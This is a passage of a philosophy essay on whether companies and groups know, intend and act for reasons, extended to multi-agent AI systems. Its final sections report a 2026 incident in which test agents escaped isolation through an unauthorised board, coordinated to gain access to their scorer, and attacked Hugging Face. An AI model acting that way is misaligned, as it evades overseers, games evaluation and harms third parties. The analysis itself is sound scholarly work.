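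Courts have been similarly cautious about securities fraud. In *Jackson v. Abernathy*, investors claimed that the makers of a surgical gown had misled them. Some employees allegedly knew that the gown had failed quality tests, but the court held that this wasn't enough to attribute a fraudulent state of mind to the companies.

A Texas jury recently heard an even clearer instruction in a case about Exxon's statements on its oil and gas assets for 2015. According to Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026), the judge told the jurors to consider the official who made, ordered or approved a statement, or who supplied information for it. They could find that the company had the required state of mind only if a single official had it. The jury found for Exxon and its former officers on every claim. Goodwin, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, considers the instruction particularly important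 to the outcome, but the jury might have reached the same verdict without it.

Hyska's drug company example shows how much this wording could matter. The spokesperson who made the statement believed it, and the directors who knew the truth had no part in making it. If the scheming executive only kept people apart, and did not order, approve or supply information for the statement, the company might lack the required state of mind under this instruction. The trial judge's instruction in the SAIC case, by contrast, would have let a jury combine what they all knew.

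### The mind of the company in English law

English criminal law has traditionally identified a company with the people who direct it. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price after the cheaper packs ran out. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if the offence was another person's fault and the company itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords accepted this defence, holding that the manager was "another person" because only those who direct a company's affairs, such as its board, can act as the company itself.

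The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened this rule for economic offences, including fraud and bribery. Since December 2023, a company has also been guilty if a senior manager commits such an offence while acting within his actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is, roughly, someone with a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed extending the rule to other offences.

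The 2023 Act increases the number of people whose offences count as the company's, but doesn't allow prosecutors to combine one manager's knowledge with another's intention. The differences between the rules are easiest to see if we ask whether a company would have the relevant knowledge in some simple cases:

| Rule | Three junior employees each know a part | One junior employee knows everything | One director knows everything |
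|---|---|---|---|
| *Bank of New England* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D.C. Circuit on false claims | No, but the company may have been reckless | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction in the Exxon case | No | Only if she is an official with a part in the statement | Only if the director had a part in it |
| *Tesco v Nattrass* | No | No | Yes |

### Knowing and being treated as knowing

These differences make more sense if the rules are meant to settle when a company should be punished or pay compensation, rather than to describe what it really knows. Whether a bank knows something shouldn't depend on which statute the prosecutor relies on. The D.C. Circuit described the False Claims Act as a law designed to punish and deter fraud, and worried about penalising honest mistakes. In *Bank of New England*, the trial judge told the jury that the bank was "deemed" to know certain things, which could be true even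 if it didn't know them.

A collective-knowledge rule might therefore be justified even if the bank doesn't know everything its employees know, because the rule gives the bank a reason to make sure its tellers talk to one another. Conversely, a court might refuse to combine employees' knowledge because the penalties are severe, without denying that the company knew.

The cases still suggest that we can blame an organisation for not knowing something. If Y's department had made it difficult to report harassment, we could blame it for that, even if it had no evidence about X. Philosophers can therefore reject pooling without excusing organisations that keep themselves ignorant, as long as they accept that ignorance can itself be reckless.

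The courts also did not need to ask whether a bank can know that a withdrawal is reportable without knowing what money is. Its tellers know what money is, and nobody at the trial had any reason to prove it. Schmitt could accept all of these judgments as rules about when to hold companies liable and still deny that the bank has the supporting beliefs he thinks an agent needs.

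## Whether a group can act without a reason of its own

When we praise or blame people, we usually consider why they acted as well as what they did and knew. A bank that breaks a reporting rule to please a good customer seems worse than one that breaks it by misreading it. To judge groups in this way, we must be able to identify their reasons. Bratman thinks that a group can intend to do something even if none of its own attitudes explains why.

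### The medical supply company

Bratman imagines a company that intends to send medical supplies to a country. As Brown describes the example, people in the company support the shipment for different reasons, such as reducing human suffering, keeping promises to donors, obeying the law and supporting the local government. The company's rules of procedure determine that it will send the supplies, but not why. Bratman says the company may not need to take a stand on which of these reasons is its own.

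Those four reasons are compatible, so the company could adopt them all. But suppose one director hopes the shipment will keep the local government in power, while another hopes that people who get their medicine from abroad will see how little the government does for them and vote it out. The company can't sensibly adopt both aims. Roth notes that an institution whose members might disagree like this can benefit from not saying why it is acting. If the directors had to agree on a reason first, they might never send the shipment.

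The company still has reasons for much of what it does. It charters a plane to send the supplies, and it applies for an export licence so that the plane can leave. The company's own attitudes leave only the intention to send the supplies unexplained.

### The break with Davidson and Anscombe

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. That sense is hard to specify exactly. Someone who knocks a cup off a table and explains that she was startled gives a cause, not a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply at all if she replies that she didn't know she was doing it.

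*Group Action Without Group Minds* (Silver 2021) calls modern versions of Davidson's theory of action the standard account. For Davidson, a reason consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the action will help to achieve it. If Silver walks to the fridge because he wants milk and believes there is some inside, that desire and belief are his reason. A person can have several reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. According to Davidson, the reason she acts on is the one that causes her to act.

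Both philosophers think we understand an intentional action by seeing what made it worth doing from the agent's point of view. Roth says Bratman doesn't require this of institutions, and regards that as an advantage of his theory.

The disagreement with Anscombe is smaller than it looks. She allows that people sometimes do things intentionally for no reason, as when someone doodles. Her question "Why?" still applies to the doodler even if the answer is "For no reason", just as we can ask someone how much money is in her pocket even if the answer is "None".

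But shipping medicine isn't much like doodling. If a woman spent six months buying, packing and exporting insulin and then told us she had no particular reason, we would suspect that she was hiding one or didn't understand herself. The company is less puzzling because we know why each director voted for the shipment. Their reasons explain how the decision came about, although the company may have had no reason of its own.

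### Reasons without group minds

Bratman attributes intentions to groups without insisting on reasons. Silver does insist on reasons, but he doesn't think groups need intentions or any other mental states. He argues that mental states matter to a person's actions because they allow her to notice reasons and respond to them. A group's members can do this for the group.

Silver's example is Amazon's purchase of the grocery chain Whole Foods. Analysts looked for companies that would fit Amazon's strategy, and the directors considered the proposal in light of it. The employees may all have had private reasons for doing their jobs, but they would explain their work on the purchase by pointing to the strategy. Silver concludes that the strategy gave Amazon its reason.

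This works because the same consideration guided people throughout Amazon. In the medical supply company, the packers can explain their work by citing the directors' decision, but the directors made that decision without a shared consideration. Silver would have to find one, or else explain how the shipment can be the company's action without it.

He also explains why it matters which reason an agent acts on. Suppose he waves to greet a friend, forgetting his promise to stop waving to her. He greets her intentionally, because that is why he waved, but offends her unintentionally.

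The company's shipment relieves suffering and also strengthens the local government. If the company has taken no stand on its reasons, there may be no fact about which of these it did on purpose, and we can say only that it intentionally sent the supplies. If the government later jails its opponents, critics will want to know whether the company meant to strengthen it or merely accepted that as a side effect. The director who hoped to keep the government in power can explain only his own intention.

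### Two firms with the same green policy

Brown objects that Bratman's theory leaves us unable to evaluate institutions properly. If a woman helps her elderly aunt because the aunt needs help, and her brother helps to increase his chances of a large inheritance, only the sister deserves praise. Similarly, suppose two companies adopt the same green policy, one to help the environment and the other to attract customers who will pay more for green products. We would praise only the first for helping the environment, and to do that we must be able to say that the two companies acted for different reasons.

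Bratman does allow an institution to have a further aim. Its procedure can make the aim part of the decision, so that the company decides to send supplies *in order to reduce human suffering*. Bratman calls this "induced teleology". He adds that the company's actions must then be responsive to the aim. For instance, if the supplies were all going to hospitals that already had plenty, the company would have to consider sending them elsewhere.

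Brown argues that writing an aim into a decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting for that reason.

To show that it isn't necessary, she supposes that neither green company's decision mentions an aim. One company has always put profit before everything else, while the other has often accepted lower returns for the sake of the environment. It seems plausible that only the second adopts the policy for the environment's sake, although their decisions have the same wording.

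To show that it isn't sufficient, she describes an oil company that decides to reduce its activity in a river delta "in order to safeguard birdlife". The company cares only about profit, but it knows that its customers and investors like to see concern for nature, so it has a commercial reason to mention the birds in its decision.

Bratman's requirement of responsiveness doesn't exclude this company. If green investors check whether the birds are doing well, a company that wants their money will make sure they are. It might change its plans when a survey finds fewer nests.

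Brown makes a similar point about beliefs. A government might officially accept that humans aren't changing the climate, on the ground that left-wing agitators have fabricated the evidence. But its real reason, both for denying climate change and for giving that ground, might be that it fears the voters.

We can try to identify the oil company's real reason by asking what it would do if the investors stopped checking. If it would go back to the delta at once, it wasn't acting for the birds. Bratman could use such facts, since they are partly about what an institution's procedures would produce in other circumstances. But they depend on more than a single decision. We learn that a green company cares about the environment from what it has done with its factories, suppliers and investments over several years. A firm founded last week, with one green policy and no settled way of weighing nature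 against profit, might have neither reason.

If this is right, an institution can have a reason it has never written down, but only if its decisions, or the decisions it would make, follow a pattern. One isolated intention is not enough, although the pattern could be confined to a few subjects.

### Drawing the reason from the members

Bratman could instead say that an institution's reasons depend on its members' reasons. Requiring every member to have the same reason would be too strict. As Brown points out, a government can cut taxes to stimulate the economy even if one minister only wants to reduce the tax on his own company. She considers two weaker proposals:

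- **Threshold:** an institution does something for a certain reason if and only if enough of the relevant members support doing it for that reason.
- **Conjunction:** an institution does something for a certain reason if and only if at least one member plays her part in it for that reason.

Both proposals have versions for belief, on which the members' reasons for believing something determine the institution's reasons.

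The threshold proposal needs a figure for how many members are enough. Brown asks why it should be 70% rather than 71%. If the choice is arbitrary, it will also be arbitrary whether an institution deserves blame. This objection isn't decisive, because many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary. We could say that the government clearly acts to stimulate the economy if nineteen of its twenty ministers have that reason, and that its reason is unclear if eleven do. Praise and blame can also come in degrees.

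Brown uses an example of Jennifer Lackey's that is a harder case for the threshold proposal. All sixty guards at a museum justifiably believe that some guard is planning to steal a painting, but each infers this from her suspicion of a particular guard. The first twenty have good grounds for thinking that Albert is planning a theft, the next twenty suspect only Bernard, and the last twenty suspect only Cecil.

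The group seems justified in believing that one of the guards is planning a theft. But only a third of the guards base their belief on any one suspicion. If the threshold is more than a third, there is no reason for which the group believes it, so it isn't clear how the belief can be justified. Lowering the threshold to a third wouldn't help if there were four suspects, with fifteen guards basing their belief on each suspicion, because the share would then fall to a quarter.

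The conjunction proposal gives a better answer. The group believes that there is a thief because Albert is planning a theft, *and* Bernard is, *and* Cecil is. Although no guard has this combined reason, it supports the group's belief very well.

Brown rejects the conjunction proposal too. She argues that because an institution can act for a reason only if it has that reason, the proposal implies that an institution has every reason any of its members has. That brings back the problems with pooled evidence.

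This argument seems to prove less than Brown needs. The conjunction proposal implies that if a member takes part in a group's action for a reason, the group has that reason. But it need not imply anything about reasons that play no part in what the group does or believes. So a supporter of the proposal can deny that Y's department had evidence of the harassment, since nobody acted on her knowledge on the department's behalf.

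The proposal still gives implausible results in the cases it does cover. It implies that if one minister supports the tax cut to help his own company, the government cuts taxes partly to help that company. If a packer loads the medical supplies only to earn her wages, the company sends them abroad partly so that she will be paid. And if the two directors have opposite hopes for the local government, the company sends the supplies both to keep that government in power and to remove it.

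The guards' suspicions can be combined because they all support the same conclusion and all three could be true, but the directors' hopes can't form one coherent purpose. We might therefore accept the conjunction proposal for some beliefs without accepting it for actions. We would also need to exclude private motives such as the packer's, perhaps by counting only the reasons that members give on the group's behalf.

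### Reasons in the group's own record

Brown, in *Group Belief for a Reason* (2022), argues by contrast that a group can believe something for a reason even though none of its members believes it for that reason. The employees who voted on giving up a pay rise might be an example. None of them accepted all three premises, but we can say that the group decided to give up the rise because the danger was serious, the device was effective and the cost was bearable.

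The prize committee also has a reason of its own, because its first two judgments explain the third. The medical supply company might have thousands of judgments about drugs, customs rules and aeroplanes but none that explains why it sends the shipment. A group's reasons come from the connections between its attitudes, and having attitudes on more subjects doesn't guarantee those connections.

A recorded reason isn't always the real one, as the oil company shows. But eligibility would be one of the committee's real reasons if its awards changed whenever the judges found they had been wrong about who was eligible.

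### Answering for a decision

Hindriks proposes that if institutions can act for no reason, a morally accountable agent will avoid doing so. He doesn't try to prove that institutions can't act for no reason.

One reason to favour this proposal is that other people need to know what to expect. Suppose a clinic asks whether it can rely on another shipment next year. If the company is keeping a promise to its donors, the shipments may end once it has done so. If it is trying to reduce suffering, they should continue for as long as people need the medicine. A company that hasn't settled on a reason for the shipments can't tell the clinic which to expect. It also has no agreed purpose to guide its decision if the supplies turn out to be doing harm.

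There are also good reasons for a group to leave its purpose open. Members of parliament with opposed philosophies may agree to ban child labour without agreeing on why it is wrong, and it would be foolish to delay the ban until they did. Similarly, the medical company's directors may do more good by sending the supplies than by arguing about politics.

Hindriks's proposal needn't require the directors to settle everything. They could adopt a modest reason that they all accept, such as that the clinics have run out of antibiotics, and leave out their views about the government. The clinic would then have some idea what to expect next year, and the company would have grounds to stop if the clinics no longer needed the drugs. If the directors couldn't agree even on that reason, the public might reasonably doubt that they should be sending anything.

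The proposal is about how an accountable agent will behave, so it doesn't imply that a company with no reason isn't an agent, or even that it can't be accountable. When a person does something harmful and says she had no reason, we don't usually excuse her, and we may blame her for not having thought about it. The same criticism of the company makes sense only if it could have considered why it was sending the supplies.

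### A group's first belief

An argument that Arto Laitinen calls *the problem of the first belief* casts doubt on whether groups can do this. Suppose a new prize committee forms its beliefs only by voting, and its members' beliefs don't automatically count as its own. After its first vote, it has exactly one belief, that a certain novel is eligible. If holism is true, this causes three problems:

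- A belief can't exist alone, so the committee doesn't yet have one.
- A belief gets its content from related beliefs, so the committee's judgment has no content.
- Even if the judgment has content, the committee has no other beliefs with which to understand it.

The functional definition of belief offers an answer to the existence problem, and the content problem is less serious if the committee's judgment gets its meaning from the language its members speak. But neither answer shows that the *committee* understands its judgment, because something can have a meaning without understanding anything, as a pawn does in chess.

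Understanding matters for accountability because someone who answers for her conduct must be able to consider reasons for and against it. A dog can chase a cat to catch it, but we don't ask the dog to justify the chase. If the committee understands its judgments no better than the pawn understands chess, we can correct it or shut it down, but blaming it would be odd.

We could avoid the problem by saying that the committee inherits every belief its members share, but then the committee would be hard to distinguish from another with the same members. A more limited proposal is that it inherits only their understanding of words. The committee could then understand "novel" without a vote, but its understanding could also change whenever its members' did, even if the committee had done nothing.

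The order in which a group forms its beliefs probably matters less than this argument suggests. A committee could begin with many beliefs by adopting a fifty-clause charter at its first meeting, but those beliefs would be of little help if nobody could see why a reader's letter alleging plagiarism was important.

The committee needs a way to use its members' understanding. Suppose the secretary has to read complaints, the chair has to put serious ones on the agenda, and the judges have to decide for the committee whether a complaint is a reason to withdraw the prize. The committee can then respond to the reader's argument even though it had no earlier belief about plagiarism. If we accept that members can reason for a group, it is hard to see why they can't also understand a complaint for it, which would answer the objection that only the secretary, the chair and the judges understand the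 letter.

### How much breadth each standard requires

If Pettit is right that his bottle-lifting robot is flexible enough to be an agent, so is the medical supply company, even if it has never formed a view about why it sends supplies. It can find another plane when the first breaks down, and it can cancel the order if the clinics close. Being an agent therefore seems to require only a very narrow range of beliefs.

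An agent that can answer for what it does must meet a higher standard. It needs reasons it can give to other people, and it must be able to change its mind when they give it better ones. The people it affects may raise subjects it has never considered. The company might hear from a doctor that a drug is unsafe for children, from a journalist that soldiers are selling the supplies, and from a local pharmacist that free medicine is ruining her business. To respond to all three, it must be able to form judgments about medicine, crime and trade, and have some view about which harms and promises matter.

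The company doesn't need to hold all these judgments in advance, and most of them can begin as beliefs of its members. But it has to adopt some of them as its own once they bear on what it is doing. If a director knows about the soldiers but the company has no way of taking this into account, the company can't answer the journalist.

How broad a group's beliefs must be for it to be accountable therefore depends on how many people it affects and in what ways. The prize committee can probably manage with views about books, fairness, honesty and money. A government whose decisions affect health, work, family life and war must be able to take a position on all of these. Schmitt's requirement of beliefs on diverse topics is more plausible as a condition for being accountable than as a condition for being an agent, although even an accountable committee needn't have opinions on subjects unrelated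 to its effects on people.

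## Systems made of several AI models

The groups discussed so far consist of people. Software developers now build *composite AI systems*, in which several AI models work on a task together through messages, shared memory or a common plan. Such a system may have a plan of only a few lines, while its members can answer questions on almost any subject. It is therefore much like the prize committee, except that philosophers disagree about whether AI models have beliefs, while nobody doubts that people do.

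### Three model instances plan a summer fair

Suppose the residents' association hands the planning of its summer fair to three instances of one language model. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of writing. The training fixes a large set of numbers, called weights. An *instance* is a running copy of the model, which uses these weights and whatever text it has received during its work. One instance plans the fair, another writes to suppliers, and another keeps the accounts. They share a log with four entries:

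- The fair is in the park on 14 June.
- It may cost up to £2,000.
- A brass band will play at three o'clock.
- The tents must arrive by noon.

Each instance handles its own kind of task, and only the planner may change the log.

The log doesn't include what a tent is for or the fact that brass bands are loud, but any of the three instances could explain both. So the collective record is narrow, and the broad supporting beliefs, if they are beliefs, are in the weights that all three instances use.

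On the functional definition, an instance might well believe that the fair is in June. A follower of Davidson would also ask whether it has the concept of a belief. Someone persuaded by Searle's Chinese Room might say it handles words without understanding them.

This dispute affects the four views differently. If the instances have no beliefs, they can't supply any to the system. The system could then be an agent only if its organisation alone were enough to make it one.

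### Group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies and some AI systems are agents in the same sense. For him, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. These conditions do not require a brain or a human body. List suggests viewing group agents as AI systems that run on social "hardware", meaning people and their procedures, whereas a robot runs on electronics.

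List treats successful interpretation as evidence that something meets the three conditions, whereas Dennett thinks that being an agent consists in being interpretable as one. The evidence is good when we can't explain what a system does without attributing agency to it. Firms and states pass this test, in his view, but workers on strike don't, because we can explain a strike by what the individual workers want and do.

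He notes that researchers who work on multi-agent systems typically study how the agents interact more than whether the whole system is an agent. He also points out that his two cases differ, because the attitudes of a group's members make up the group's attitudes, while an AI system's designers only cause it to have its attitudes. The fair-planning system's developers only caused it to exist, but the states of its three instances partly make up whatever attitudes it has, so it is more like a committee than a single model is.

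List's main concern is responsibility. He tentatively proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have engineered it to be a moral agent or somebody has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a liability agreement can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only if we already have independent grounds for holding a group responsible. These objections concern the regulation of AI agents and don't show that there are none. According to the programme of the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, David Storrs-Fox was to ask at a 2025 workshop whether a group agent made up of people and AI can be blameworthy.

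### The four views applied to the fair

Schmitt would probably deny that the fair-planning system is an agent. Its log concerns only the fair, and he requires beliefs on diverse topics. He would also ask whether the instances reason jointly from "The tents must arrive by noon". One instance may conclude that the lorry has to leave by ten, and another that an early delivery costs more, without reasoning together. If models have beliefs at all, a single instance comes closer to meeting Schmitt's requirement than the system of three.

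For Pettit, how the system responds to change matters more. Suppose the council announces that it will close the park on 14 June. The planner changes the fair's location in the log to the school, and the other instances redirect the tents and tell the band. The system has then revised a judgment and acted on the revision. If the log lists the school but the tents still go to the park, the system lacks rational unity. And if the planner ignores everything the others report, we have little reason to look for an agent beyond the planner.

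Popescu's view allows the instances to supply the beliefs missing from the log, if they have beliefs. Bratman also requires a kernel of participants who accept the system's rule. An instance that obeys the rule only because it is in its instructions may be more like the judge who does her job to get paid. The kernel might then be the residents who set up the system, in which case the institution would include them as well as the three instances.

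On Lackey's account, a system made of three copies of one model would have nearly every belief that a single copy has. So the view that organisations hold many beliefs of their own seems at first to fit this system best.

But the same would be true of every other system built from that model. Suppose the brass band also uses three instances of the model to negotiate its fee. The two systems would agree about music, tents, money and almost everything else, although one is trying to lower the fee and the other to raise it. We could distinguish them only by their logs and instructions. The beliefs in the weights give both systems a wide range of beliefs, but we can't learn from them what either system has decided.

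### Copies and resets

Copies of one model can more easily meet Bratman's condition that members' beliefs mustn't diverge too much. They differ only in the text they have received and in the random variation that developers often allow in their output, whereas five human judges have read different books and may understand "novel" in slightly different ways.

Agreement among copies of one model is also less informative. If three people who have worked at different fairs all say that a tent will stand up to the wind, each opinion adds some evidence. Three copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, so their unanimous vote may be little better evidence than a single answer. The discursive dilemma also never arises among copies that agree about everything, which weakens Pettit's main reason for distinguishing a group's judgments from its members'.

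We might describe the fair-planning system as one agent working in three places. Rovane's theory allows for this, since it doesn't tie a point of view to one human being. But the instances don't automatically share what they learn as they work. If a supplier emails one instance to say that its price has doubled, the others will go on planning with the old price until somebody updates the log.

The operator can also replace members. If she stops all three instances and starts three new ones, they can read the log and carry on with the same background knowledge. A prize committee that lost all its judges could hardly recover so easily. But if the operator switches to a different model, the supporting beliefs may all change at once, even though the log stays the same.

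This power can make it unclear whose judgment the log contains. An operator who dislikes a decision could restart the planner until it produced another. If the instances voted, she could also win any vote by starting more copies of an instance that agreed with her. A system she managed this way would be rather like Pettit's remote-controlled puppet.

### Ten models play a guessing game

Several instances can work on one task without forming an organised group. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for a way to tell from the instances' behaviour whether they have formed one. He used a game that other researchers had developed for people. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many of them there are. After each round they learn only whether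 the total was too high or too low.

The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. Suppose the target is 300 and all ten agents guess 20. The total is 200, which is too low, so they all raise their guesses to 40. The total is then 400, which is too high, so they all go back to 20. If five had gone up to 40 while the others stayed at 20, they would have reached 300.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions:

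- **Plain:** the agents received only the instructions for the game.
- **Persona:** each agent also received an invented identity, with a name, an occupation and a personality.
- **Theory of mind:** the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

He then measured *synergy*, the information that several things provide together but not separately. For example, suppose a lamp is on if and only if exactly one of two switches is up, and somebody sets each switch by tossing a coin. We learn nothing about the lamp from the position of one switch, but we can work out whether it is on from the positions of both.

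One of Riedl's tests compares the whole group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t (the total minus the target), and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. If S is positive, the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the sum of the information from each agent's guess.

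Riedl found positive synergy in all three conditions when he combined the groups, and the combined result was highly significant. The evidence from single groups is weak, because only about 3.5% of them passed the usual 5% significance test on this measure, which is no more than we would expect by chance.

In the theory-of-mind groups, the guesses of three agents taken together helped to predict the group's next error, which they didn't do reliably in the other conditions. More of these groups also had agents with distinct, lasting habits. Riedl describes this as a change from a collection of individuals to a collective. But the guesses of three agents generally predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, and the theory-of-mind groups did not solve the game significantly more often than the rest.

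Neither synergy nor redundancy, which is information that the agents have in common, predicted success on its own. Groups with both did better, which suggests that agents need to work toward the same goal and also do different things. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's study as a test of whether a system of several agents is more than the sum of its parts. But Riedl didn't compare his groups with a single agent, and he used only one task.

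He also warns that synergy does not indicate sophisticated cognition, since it can arise in processes as simple as contagion. The two switches have perfect synergy, but nobody considers them an agent. Riedl's groups kept no shared record and had no procedure for adopting a different goal, so by Pettit's standard of flexibility they are closer to the strangers who rescue a child at the beach than to a company.

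### When every member gains by joining

A different approach is to ask whether the members would be better off as parts of a larger agent. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, are interested in subagents inside a single model, such as a helpful and a hostile tendency. Their mathematics applies to anything we can represent in the following way:

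- An agent i is a probability distribution Pᵢ over a set of possible outcomes.
- Its welfare if outcome o occurs is log Pᵢ(o), so it prefers the outcomes to which it gives a higher probability.
- Several agents combine into P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ. The weights β are positive and add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
- An agent gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher under P than under its own distribution.

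Lee and colleagues treat what an agent expects as what it wants. This is odd, since a person can expect rain and hope for sun, but they justify it on the grounds that training rewards a language model for giving a high log-probability to the text it sees.

Suppose two agents with equal weights are choosing where to hold the fair. Both favour the park, but they disagree about the second-best place:

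| | Park | School | Church hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Agent B | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Combination | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

With equal weights, we multiply the two probabilities for each place and take the square root. This gives 0.90, 0.04 and 0.04, which we divide by their sum, 0.98, to get the last row. Using natural logarithms, A's expected welfare is about −0.375 under its own distribution and −0.360 under the combination, so A gains. The combination moves some probability from the school to the church hall, which A likes less, but it also moves some to the park. B gains equally because its position mirrors A's.

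If we had averaged the two distributions, the result would have been 90%, 5% and 5%, and each agent's expected welfare would have fallen to about −0.417. Lee and colleagues prove that under averaging, no agent can gain unless another loses. They also prove that two agents with different distributions can't both gain if there are only two outcomes, because the combined probability of each outcome lies between the agents' own. If both agents favour the park, it becomes less likely than it was for the agent that favours it more. If they favour different places, each agent's favourite becomes less likely than it was for that agent.

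With three or more outcomes, a group of any size can benefit every agent in it, but in some groups at least one agent loses whatever the weights. An agent may also gain by joining a group while one of its subagents loses.

These results show when members would welcome a combination, but not whether the combination is an agent. Four judges can lose a vote and wish they had never joined the prize committee, but the committee may still stand by its decision and revise it on new evidence. Conversely, the combination of A and B is only a list of three probabilities, which doesn't specify how to respond if the council closes the park. Identical copies neither gain nor lose, because combining a distribution with itself changes nothing. The test therefore gives no reason to combine three copies of one model that have read the same text, or to keep them apart.

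### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a far larger scale than in Riedl's game, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On the same day METR, which evaluates AI models, published the fullest evidence about how the agents worked together, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR describes what the agents believed and wanted, based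 on their messages and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. We can follow its usage without deciding whether these were real beliefs.

The agents had similar goals. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR used AI tools to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 wanted information about the automated scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the collective.

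So most of the agents may have joined for their own benefit, like the picnickers who each run to the same shelter to get out of the rain. But some agents also risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. One of them wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

Pettit thinks that members of a group agent must regard its attitudes as *ours*. The agents often wrote "we", but many used the word for themselves alone. One contrasted a benefit to the team with "our chance", meaning its own chance of passing. Their use of "we" is therefore weaker evidence that they met Pettit's condition than it seems.

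They also shared a record. Agents posted results on the board, took charge of jobs, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and more time left. METR observed that agents often understood messages that seemed to lack context, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models. About 95% of those involved in the attack were instances of a single model. Their shared background could supply what the messages left out, as it does for the log about the fair.

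The best candidate for a belief of the whole group is the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would read the record of each agent's work to check whether it had cheated. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents worked on projects that made sense only if it did. This premise guided them much as a false entry about the park would guide the three instances planning the fair. Still, the board had no procedure for adopting or withdrawing the premise on everyone's behalf, and each agent could have picked it up independently from the same published paper.

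### One agent or many

The board's users adjusted to new information, sometimes as a group. When unexplained resets interrupted their work, some agents blamed a shortage of memory. Others reported cases that didn't fit, and the explanation lost support. In one team, the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding. A colleague looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. The first agent later returned, thanked it and left the file alone. This team had roles, a rule about who could act and a way to continue when a member disappeared, which makes it a fairly good candidate for a small group agent.

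Coordination was less reliable elsewhere. One agent waited about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when none arrived. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. By Bratman's standard, a decision that so many participants overlook may not guide the group well enough to be its intention.

On 11 July, after an agent posted a breakthrough, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and turned to Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours took part. A single agent with a new plan might change direction like this, but if hundreds of near-copies with similar aims read the same news, we should expect many of them to make the same choice even without a group agent. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but this doesn't rule out a group agent, since List allows the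 members of one to disagree.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity soon fell sharply. The board had no procedure for replacing coordinators, as a company normally has for replacing its directors, but another agent was coordinating some of the work by the next day. The board's record also remained, and agents that found it after 13 July adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had introduced.

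On List's test, we would need to show that we can't explain these events without treating the board's users as one agent. METR mostly explains them by what particular agents read, wanted and asked one another to do, even where it describes what "the board" achieved. METR also warns that the AI tools it relied on may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The evidence therefore supports many cooperating agents better than one large one, though a few teams may have been small group agents. The case for a single agent would be stronger if a VETO had reliably stopped everyone, or if the agents had had a way to discover that their premise about the scorer was false and drop it together.
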